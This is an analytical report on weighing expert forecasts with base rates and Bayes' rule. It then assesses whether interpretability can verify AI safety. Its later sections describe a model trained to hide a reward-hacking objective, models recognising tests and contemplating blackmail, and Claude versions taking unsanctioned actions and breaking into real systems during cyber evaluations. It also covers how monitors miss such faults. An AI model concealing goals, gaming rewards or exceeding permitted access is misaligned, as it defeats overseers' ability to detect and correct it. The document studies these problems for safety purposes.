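logit(q) = logit(base rate) + w × [logit(forecast) − average logit of such forecasts]

The part in square brackets measures how much more confident the researcher is than others who make the same kind of forecast. A forecast made with average confidence therefore leaves the base rate unchanged.

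The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 for 50%, 2.20 for 90%, 4.60 for 99% and −2.20 for 10%. Moving from 90% to 99%, which cuts the chance of failure tenfold, is a slightly larger step on this scale than moving from 50% to 90%, which cuts it fivefold. A logit x converts back to the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The first example of a weight in this report used percentage points, which are simpler than logits but can produce impossible answers. If the base rate is 5%, the average forecast is 60% and this speaker's forecast is 40%, a weight of 1 gives −15% when applied to percentage points and about 2% when applied to logits.

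### A forecast of 90% from a clinical investigator

Suppose that one of the investigators whom Benjamin and colleagues surveyed gave a 90% chance of a positive primary result. The base rate in their sample was 43.3% and the average forecast was 59.6%. The published results include the average forecast but not the average logit, so this calculation approximates the average logit by the logit of the average:

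logit(q) = −0.27 + w × (2.20 − 0.39)

The probability is 43% with a weight of 0, about 65% with a weight of 0.5, and about 82% with a weight of 1. Even full weight does not raise it to 90%, because investigators in general were too optimistic. Using the median forecast of 66% instead of the average would lower the last two probabilities to 62% and 78%.

The 43.3% was available only after the results came in. Before then, an outsider could have used the team's other base rate, 48.3%, which came from the past success rates of drugs at each phase of testing. With a weight of 0.5, the resulting probability would have been 70%.

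The formula doesn't work for a forecast of 100%, because the logit of 100% is infinite. With a weight of 0.5, treating the forecast as 95% gives 73%, and treating it as 99% gives 86%. If someone claims to be certain, it helps to ask what odds they would accept in a bet.

### How large the weight should be

Kahneman and Tversky suggest estimating a forecaster's accuracy from pairs of cases. If the forecaster orders a share p of the pairs correctly, the weight is roughly 2p − 1, which is 0 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC is p for pairs of one success and one failure, so the investigators' AUCs of 0.76, 0.64 and 0.55 suggest weights of about 0.5 for primary results, 0.3 for recruitment and 0.1 for completion dates.

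The table shows what an outsider should make of a 90% forecast of each event.

| Weight | Positive primary result | Full recruitment | Completion on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 43% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 45% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 49% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 54% | 22% |
| 1 | 82% | 64% | 35% |

These weights are rough. Kahneman and Tversky called their rule a crude approximation and designed it for quantities such as book sales, not logits. Sampling error also makes the AUC for primary results uncertain, and its plausible range implies a weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and so an answer between 57% and 73%.

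The weight given to forecasts of completion dates should be close to 0. The plausible range of the AUC for these forecasts, 0.47 to 0.62, includes 0.5, which is chance. Of the trials that investigators thought would probably finish on time, 14% did, compared with 13.4% of all trials. Investigators' optimism about the result was more informative. Of the trials they expected to succeed, 56% had a positive result, compared with 43.3% overall.

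The base rate matters more here than the weight given to the forecast. Replacing the sample's 13.4% with the wider registry's 27.3% would double the final probability from 15% to 30%, a bigger change than raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.5.

Many fields have no scored forecasts that show how optimistic their researchers are on average, so an outsider has to use a correction from another field. The clinical data show that this correction should come from forecasts of the same kind of event. On average, investigators overstated the odds of a positive result about twofold, the odds of full recruitment fivefold and the odds of finishing on time seventeenfold. An outsider who applied the twofold correction to a promised completion date would still be far too optimistic.

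### When the speaker gains from good news

Sometimes the only evidence is an announcement, such as a chief executive's statement that a product will arrive next year. Bayes' rule shows how much to learn from it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if success is coming / chance of the statement if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the executive announces success 90% of the time when it is coming and 60% of the time when it isn't, and otherwise says it isn't coming. The likelihood ratio of an announcement is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If the outsider started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the announcement raises the odds to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. For a speaker who announces success 90% of the time when it is coming but only 10% of the time when it isn't, the same announcement would raise the probability to 50%.

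An admission from the same executive is much stronger evidence. It happens 10% of the time when success is coming and 40% of the time when it is not, so it divides the odds by four and lowers the probability to under 3%. Following an earlier model by Calvert, Myers (1998) argued in *When biased advice is a good thing* that, in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Similarly, outsiders should take more notice when a fusion company moves its own date back than when it repeats the old one.

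The executive's false announcements could be honest mistakes or deliberate exaggerations, and the 60% covers both. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) built a model of appeals to expert opinion that treats expertise and trustworthiness separately. This distinction is useful when deciding what to ask next, because a bet may discourage exaggeration but won't correct a speaker who sincerely believes in a bad plan.

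Speakers can mislead by choosing which true statements to make. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the chance that the coin favours heads is about 89%. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is about 6%. So when a laboratory announces three successful experiments, an outsider needs to know how many it ran.

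The essay also warns against using this as an excuse to dismiss unwelcome arguments. The three heads are still evidence, and someone who already knows how all ten flips landed has no reason to discount them.

Hearing from a rival helps only partly. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts studied people who compete to influence a decision and can provide verifiable information. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant issues and what each party wants may not need this competition. If the decision-maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition generally isn't enough to bring out all the relevant information.

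### How to judge experts without being one

To choose those likelihoods, an outsider has to judge the researcher making the forecast. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) considered five kinds of evidence a layperson might use to decide reasonably which of two disagreeing experts to trust: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

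A layperson usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but can sometimes see whether experts answer each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much less reliable signs, because people can learn to debate well without learning the subject. An outsider could therefore put a critic's best objection to a laboratory head and see whether the answer addresses it.

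Counting the experts who agree overstates the evidence when they did not reach their views independently. Suppose a second executive, with the same habits as the first, also announces success. If the two reached their views independently, the odds rise by another factor of 1.5 and the probability goes from 14% to 20%, but if the second merely repeats the first, it stays at 14%. Goldman proves more generally that a second opinion adds nothing if the second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. This can be true even of someone who often disagrees. The second expert's agreement is stronger evidence if it rests on independent experiments or a careful search for flaws in the first expert's reasoning.

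Credentials partly depend on the same kind of agreement, since established members of a field award them to people who have mastered its accepted methods and beliefs. They are evidence that a researcher is competent by the field's standards, but provide little evidence of whether the field will reach its goal.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with Friedberg and colleagues' 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Studies reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when non-profits funded them and 5% of the time when drug companies did. Bias need not explain the whole gap, because companies may have funded studies of better drugs. Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious, because it is harder for outsiders to notice. A research community may habitually exaggerate its evidence to win funding, and asking more of its members would not reveal this.

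Track records may be the best evidence of all. Goldman points out that a layperson can check many of an expert's past answers without expertise, because they become easy to check later. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. A clear success forecast works the same way. Few people can tell today whether a laboratory will have a working blood test by 2028, but if the forecast included a criterion for success, anyone will be able to check it in 2029.

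Outsiders often have to judge a forecast before the forecaster has a track record. Goldman notes that a juror has no chance to investigate the records of the expert witnesses in a trial. Most researchers have also made too few clear forecasts to score. An outsider may have to rely instead on the record of the researcher's field or company, which reflects the group more than the person.

### Updating on later evidence

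The last step of the procedure also uses Bayes' rule. The clinical investigator's 90% forecast, for example, became 65% with a weight of 0.5. Suppose results then come in from a smaller trial of the same drug, and that such trials go well for 80% of drugs that later succeed and 40% of those that fail. A good result would double the odds and raise the probability to 79%, while a bad one would divide the odds by three and lower it to 39%.

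The evidence has to be new to the investigator. If they knew the smaller trial's result when they made the forecast, the 90% partly reflects it, and updating on it fully would count it twice.

### Goals that nobody has reached

Some goals have no past successes from which to calculate a base rate. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician, provides a starting point. If researchers have tried for n years without success, the chance that they succeed in the next m years is

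m / (n + m + 1)

The rule assumes that the chance of success is the same every year but unknown, and that before anyone tried, every value from 0% to 100% was equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success in the following year is then 1/(n + 2), so the chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying the chances of failure for each of the next m years gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and the formula is 1 minus this. For example, researchers have pursued fusion power for about 70 years without supplying electricity to a grid, so the rule gives them a 10/81, or 12%, chance of doing so in the next ten.

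The rule is much too generous to new goals. It gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so soon. Davidson's remedy is to choose a more realistic chance for the first year, 1/k, from reference classes. The formula then becomes

m / (n + m + k − 1)

Laplace's rule sets k = 2. In one of Davidson's invented examples, researchers solve 25% of hard computer science problems within 20 years, which implies that k is 61. For a goal that researchers have pursued for five years without success, the chance of success in the next five is 45% under Laplace's rule but only 7% with k = 61. The choice of k matters less for old goals, because a long run of failures outweighs the starting assumption. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* therefore accepts Laplace's rule for a question such as how long Christianity will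 last, where the religion's 2,000-year history is the main evidence.

The answer also depends on when the attempts began. Davidson applied Laplace's rule at the end of 2020 to estimate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Counting from 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth founded the field, gave 20%. Counting from the industrial revolution gave 7%, and from 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, 43%. If no start date is clearly right, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* suggests averaging the answers from several plausible dates, which would give 23% here.

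The probability from Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. The rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next ten years if each trial is a decade, but 48% if each trial is a year. Their corrected formula, m/(n + m), where n is the time without an event so far and m is the length of the forecast period, gives 50% whatever the unit. It still doesn't work for new goals, because when n is zero it makes success certain.

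A more serious problem is that effort often grows. Suppose a field did 1,000 researcher-years of work in its first 20 years and will do another 1,000 in the next five. Laplace's rule gives a 19% chance of success in those five years if each calendar year counts as a trial, but Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 50% when applied to researcher-years. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose similarly, from 4% when each trial was a calendar year to 8% when trials depended on researcher-years and 15% when they depended on the computation used to develop AI.

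Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI was to the goal or how fast it was improving. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that 8% is now far too low as an overall estimate. The rule supplies only a base rate, which an outsider still has to update on what researchers have achieved. The rule can also give too high a probability, because a goal may be impossible. Davidson gave that possibility an initial weight of 10% for AGI.

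### Are reference classes arbitrary?

A weakness of this approach is that every project belongs to many reference classes, and nobody can prove which is right. For the COVID-19 vaccines, the choice of class could change the forecast by years.

But someone who believes a two-year plan without choosing a reference class has also made a judgement about how often such plans work, usually without stating it. Naming the class lets other people check the count and propose a better class. If several reasonable classes give similar base rates, the choice hardly matters. If they give 10% and 30%, as they did for the blood test, the outsider should work out the answer for both and treat the gap as real uncertainty. If the decision would be the same either way, it can go ahead. Otherwise, it is worth finding out which class the project resembles more closely before asking for another forecast.

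### Does discounting ignore real knowledge?

The formula allows any weight from 0 to 1 on a researcher's forecast, and the record of similar forecasts should determine it. The clinical investigators' forecasts of results, for example, justified a weight of about 0.5. Insiders may object that this method dismisses an expert's years of experience as mere optimism, but it would do so only if the weight were 0.

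Knowledge also narrows uncertainty less than people expect. Kahneman and Tversky's formula, which relies on standard statistical assumptions, implies that if an expert's predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with outcomes, the range of likely outcomes for one case should still be 92% as wide as the range for the whole reference class, a result their students found hard to believe.

A related complaint is that corrected forecasts stay close to the average and so almost never predict an exceptional success. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but answer that an imperfect forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many others as exceptional. Those errors may be acceptable to an investor who can afford many failures in return for one huge success. Such an investor can still use the corrected probability, since a 10% chance may justify a bet if the reward is large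 enough.

Insiders who know more than outsiders can often share the facts behind their forecast, as vaccine researchers could in 2020. Outsiders can then check those facts and use them to adjust their own probability, however much weight they give to the insiders' confidence.

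## What interpretability would have to show to verify safety

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Some people hope it will eventually verify that a model is safe, by giving good evidence that the model has no dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who run it. Finding some of a model's dangerous tendencies is much easier, but forecasts of the two can sound alike. An outsider needs to know what the methods do and what each has achieved to tell which one a researcher is forecasting.

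### Four ways to look inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the model's state at each token is a list of thousands of numbers called an activation. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record these numbers, but a person can't tell what they mean by reading them.

The simplest tool for interpreting activations is a probe, which *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes as a freshly fitted linear decoder. To build one for lying, researchers could record activations while a model produces true and false statements, then find a weighted sum of the numbers in each activation that is high for the false statements. That sum is the probe's score. A probe takes little compute to run, but researchers can only build probes for things they have thought of and can label.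 A probe built from simple falsehoods may also fail to detect subtler ones.

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of "features" by processing a great deal of text without labels. It then breaks each activation into a small number of these features. People or other AI models name each feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. One feature might respond to chocolate in recipes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that the dictionary can have unpredictable gaps and that features are sometimes difficult to name. A name that fits well may also stop fitting when the data change, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

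Circuit tracing estimates how strongly each feature influenced a model's answer to one prompt. It produces a diagram called an attribution graph, in which researchers can look for the steps between the prompt and the answer. Each graph explains only one answer, takes skill to read, and leaves out anything missing from the dictionary of features.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce ordinary English. They consist of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a written explanation. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that help the reconstructor get close. The usual score is

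fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

The score is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstructor recovers. It is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is always exactly right. Fraser-Taliente's team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's model, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. That still left a fifth to two-fifths of the variation unrecovered, and nobody knows how much of the missing part matters for safety.

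The explanations can also be wrong. One explanation, for a passage about Korean history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the passage, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way. They put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur across several tokens. The method also takes too much compute to be practical for a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens, because each activation takes about 500 tokens to explain.

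An explanation may also give an auditor little information beyond the text that the model was reading. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Anurin that the autoencoders released for open models largely summarise their input and rely heavily on invented quotations.

### Five claims of increasing difficulty

People who say that interpretability "works" could mean any of the following.

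| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| It helps to explain an incident | The explanation leads to something that researchers can confirm by another method |
| It finds planted faults | Auditors who don't know the fault find it more often with the method than without |
| It finds unplanted faults | The method reveals a fault that nobody put there or had already noticed, and other evidence confirms it |
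| It reliably finds most faults | A low miss rate on many varied faults that resemble natural ones, with few false alarms |
| It shows that no faults remain | A very low miss rate for every dangerous kind of fault, including kinds that nobody has thought of |

A test misses when it finds no problem although there is one. Successes alone can establish the first three claims, so a method can meet them while missing most faults. The last two depend on how often the method misses. Only the last would verify safety, although a method that reliably found most faults would be very useful.

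### Explaining incidents

The evidence is strongest for explaining incidents. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to five such transcripts, each with a different language. The explanations mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This suggested that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

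In another case, they gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this.

The team also tested whether the explanations described something that affected the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, turned the original and edited explanations back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. A similar edit changed whether the model gave odd or even numbers, but that result depended on small details of the set-up and did not seem to replicate on the public version of the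 model.

These are selected cases, so they do not show how often an explanation misleads researchers. That matters less in an investigation than in a safety test, because an investigator can treat each explanation as a hypothesis and check it.

### Finding planted faults

Researchers test whether a method can find faults by planting a fault in a model and asking an auditor to discover it. Marks and colleagues designed the best-known of these auditing games, in which the target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training included made-up documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It was then trained to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For instance, it puts chocolate in recipes because, according to the documents, reward models give such recipes higher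 scores. The auditor has to work out that the model's odd habits all come from exploiting these biases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, partly because it had no information about the game. They gave it different sets of tools and graded its reports. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the autoencoder but not the target's training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as the one about chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

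This is a real improvement on a hard task, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, repeating the audit 20 times would give a 95% chance of finding the motive at least once. But about 17 of the 20 reports would be wrong, and someone auditing a real model would have no known answer to check them against.

Some details of the game favoured the autoencoder. The researchers changed the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which earlier rules had undervalued. They also asked the auditor for the root cause of the model's misalignment, which revealed that there was something to find. A safety test would also have to give the right answer for an aligned model. But when the auditor could limit its search to the part of the training data that contained the made-up documents, searching worked well and the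 autoencoder added nothing.

Simpler games use models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations for twelve such models contained the word at 14% to 27% of the positions examined. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared each altered model's activations with those of the original model and recovered the word for most models. That approach needs a version of the model from before the fault appeared, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault may not know which version that is.

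Better scores in training do not guarantee better audits. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested autoencoders for a small open model throughout their training. Every test score improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, some scores fell while the reconstructions kept getting closer to the original activations. One possible reason is that an explanation can help the reconstructor by repeating the text the model was reading, which gives an auditor no new information. Researchers who forecast rapid progress by extrapolating the reconstruction score could therefore predict the score correctly but overestimate how much audits will improve.

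### Finding unplanted faults

The best evidence that interpretability can find something nobody planted comes from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic examined whether the model could tell it was being tested. If it can, good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took transcripts from 16 evaluations and generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each response. They flagged a transcript if any explanation suggested that the model recognised a test. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. The rate was 16% in one evaluation of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% on a standard coding benchmark.

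The method did well in control tests. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude and 2 of 50 coding sessions inside Anthropic, both of which were about designing evaluations. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, the share of responses flagged fell or stayed the same in all of them. That share also rose and fell as expected when they altered the model's activations to make it more or less likely to treat a situation as a test.

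However, in an evaluation that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the autoencoder detected any suspicion. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model recognises a test.

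Awareness of a test is also not a dangerous tendency in itself. In the examples of actual misbehaviour, people usually noticed something odd in the model's behaviour and then used interpretability to explain it. Automated tests of behaviour found the calculator problem, and the answers in Russian were obvious. People have found more serious misbehaviour in the same way. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

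Such incidents could be a fairer test of interpretability than planted faults. Auditors who had not heard about an incident could examine the model's activations on unrelated tasks and predict its behaviour. If they predicted the misbehaviour more often than auditors who saw only the transcripts, that would be strong evidence for the third claim in the table.

A safety test needs to predict how a model will behave in situations that have not happened yet, and existing results give some reason to doubt that interpretability methods would do this. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested whether such methods could predict if changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than predictions made from the transcript alone. For verifying safety, this result is more worrying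 than a low score in a word game.

### How many tests it takes to rule out misses

To show that a method reliably finds faults, researchers have to measure its miss rate. Suppose they test it on n models, each with a different fault, and it finds every fault. If the true miss rate is r and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of finding every fault in 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the method does find all 300, researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%.

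In general, the upper limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is slightly too high when n is small.

| Faults tested, with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the method missed one fault, researchers would need 473 tests instead of about 300 to put a 1% limit on its miss rate. They would also have to test models without faults, since a method that flagged every model as faulty would never miss a fault.

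The tests have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. Running an auditor 300 times on the altered Haiku model would measure how often it finds that one motive, but would give little evidence about whether it can find other motives in other models. The oncologists' forecasts had the same problem, since more than a thousand forecasts covered only 25 trials. Testing the auditor on 300 models with faults planted by the same method would be better, but might still count as only a few independent tests.

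The tests also have to cover the places where faults occur. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. The same statistics apply to searches of transcripts and of activations. Even if the four incidents were independent tests, finding all of them would only limit the miss rate to 53%. They were not independent, because all four came from evaluations built by the same partner.

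The miss rate determines how much a clean result should reassure an outsider. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden motive, and that the method never raises a false alarm. If the method misses 86% of such motives, as a single audit did in the Haiku game, then by Bayes' rule a clean result lowers the probability only to 8.7%. If it misses 1%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.1%.

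### Planted and natural faults

The 3/n limit applies only to faults like the ones tested. If a laboratory checks a blood test for cancer only on samples to which it has added the cancer marker, it won't know how well the test works on patients. Similarly, checking an interpretability method only on planted faults doesn't show how well it finds faults that nobody planted.

The altered Haiku model had a motive that someone had described in writing, named after a study and taught through many documents. Explanations could therefore refer to it in a few words, and some named the Oxford study. An accidental fault may have no name and no single cause. It could be a slight tendency to cut corners that becomes dangerous only in unusual circumstances. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may hold some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, in a form that it can't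 express in words. Probes might detect such a trigger when an English explanation would not.

Auditors of planted faults may also know where to look. In the Haiku game, the researchers trained their autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model biases. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer included specific habits but not the motive. With a natural fault, nobody would know in advance which layer to choose. Bazzani and Mossing's version, which reads many layers at once, may reduce this problem.

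Planted faults could be harder to find than natural ones in some ways. Researchers trained the Haiku model to conceal its motive, while many natural faults may involve no concealment. Companies also train their models heavily to sound friendly and honest, so the advantage of examining activations over written answers may be greater in those models than in experimental ones. The success rate on planted faults might therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate on natural ones, and nobody can tell which without a good collection of natural faults.

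### Nanda's argument and the replies

In 2025, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued that interpretability was unlikely to provide highly reliable safeguards against very advanced AI. He had previously believed the opposite, based on an argument that many people find convincing. According to this argument, the only way to be sure of a model is to look inside it, because a deceptive model could tell its testers what they wanted to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal computations.

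Nanda objected that this reasoning holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Current tools make errors, and models seem to store many concepts in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. One good piece of evidence is enough to find deception, but ruling it out requires confidence that researchers have missed nothing anywhere in the model. Nobody knows how much of the model they would have to understand for that, whether 90% or 99.99%. Nanda was less sure about the distant future, because large numbers of AI researchers might make discoveries that people could not foresee.

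One reply was that near-complete understanding would be enough. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. This would work in principle but is far from current practice. Another participant in the discussion said the best explanations accounted for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they described. Nanda added that researchers could still have misread some of what they thought they understood.

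Others thought that researchers might not need to find every fault. They expected an advanced model either to help its developers correct it or to deceive them consistently, so researchers would only need to measure whether deception was common and rising or rare and falling. But a model could also behave well except in a few rare situations, and it would then look helpful in nearly every measurement.

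A third reply was that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that acts identically during testing, so some evidence from inside the model is necessary. If that is right, it is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't make the research more likely to succeed.

The most useful reply, which Nanda accepts, is that partial understanding still adds evidence. Suppose again that there is a 10% chance of a dangerous motive, and that neither of two tests gives false alarms. If a test of behaviour misses 30% of such motives, a clean result lowers the probability to 3.2%. If an interpretability test then misses half of the motives that remain, a second clean result lowers it to 1.6%. The second test would add nothing if it missed exactly the same motives as the first. Interpretability is therefore most valuable where it fails for different reasons from other tests,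 even if it is less accurate than they are.

The Opus 4.6 audit, for example, showed which evaluations the model tended to recognise, which helped researchers decide how far to trust its good behaviour in each one. METR (2026) had raised this concern in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, where its main disagreement was that the model's awareness of being tested might have made Anthropic's assessment less sensitive to problems.

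### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Companies already have to decide whether their models are safe enough to use, although no method can show that no faults remain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed in its models. It bases this on four narrower claims, about earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and the company's assessment of their behaviour and internals. Each claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. The report lists one possible shared reason, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

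METR's reviewers examined this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

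The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions did not change during the process.

METR had relied on similar reasoning a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low, partly because of the model's limited abilities. This kind of argument weakens as models become more capable, so something else will have to replace it. Interpretability is one candidate, but researchers have not yet agreed on a standard for it to meet. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control.

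## Dated claims about interpretability and how to assess them

Anthropic has set a date for meeting one such standard, though the standard is loosely worded. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI", a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, within five to ten years, which means by April 2035 at the latest.

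Neither claim's deadline has passed. The first is a goal, while the second is closer to a probability, though "strongly" could mean anything from about 70% to 95%. Both correspond to the fourth of the five claims in the previous section, that a method reliably finds most faults, but finding most faults is not enough to verify safety.

### What the goal and the bet leave open

"By 2027" could mean before the year starts, which is less than four weeks away, or before it ends. The estimates below use the later, more generous reading.

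Amodei's bet also applies only if interpretability continues "on its current trajectory". Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed direction, so if the bet fails in 2035, its defenders could say that the condition no longer held.

The evidence in Amodei's essay supported weaker claims than these. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, it had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet. In a separate exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise didn't measure how often such tools miss faults.

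Amodei had several reasons to make interpretability sound promising. Anthropic planned to use it commercially for "a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers need explanations, and was hiring interpretability researchers and investing in start-ups. Amodei also used the essay to argue for two policies. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, but thought it too early to require interpretability tests. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, arguing that a lead of one or two years could decide whether an AI MRI works in time.

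These aims don't all favour the earliest possible date. The case for the policies is strongest if the tool is achievable but might come too late. A lead over China would matter less if the tool were nearly ready, and it would not help if the tool could not be built. The date could still be right, but an outsider should give it less weight than the same date from someone with nothing to gain.

### OpenAI's four-year goal and Casper's ten predictions

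OpenAI set a more ambitious goal in July 2023, when its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment research, announced a team that would try within four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured up to the announcement. The plan included using automated interpretability to search for problems inside models. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that success was not guaranteed.

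Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The deadline is still seven months away, but the team lasted only ten months. Fusion researchers had a similar problem when Congress did not fund the 1976 plan. An outsider who considered only the scientific difficulty of OpenAI's goal would have missed the risk that the company might stop pursuing it.

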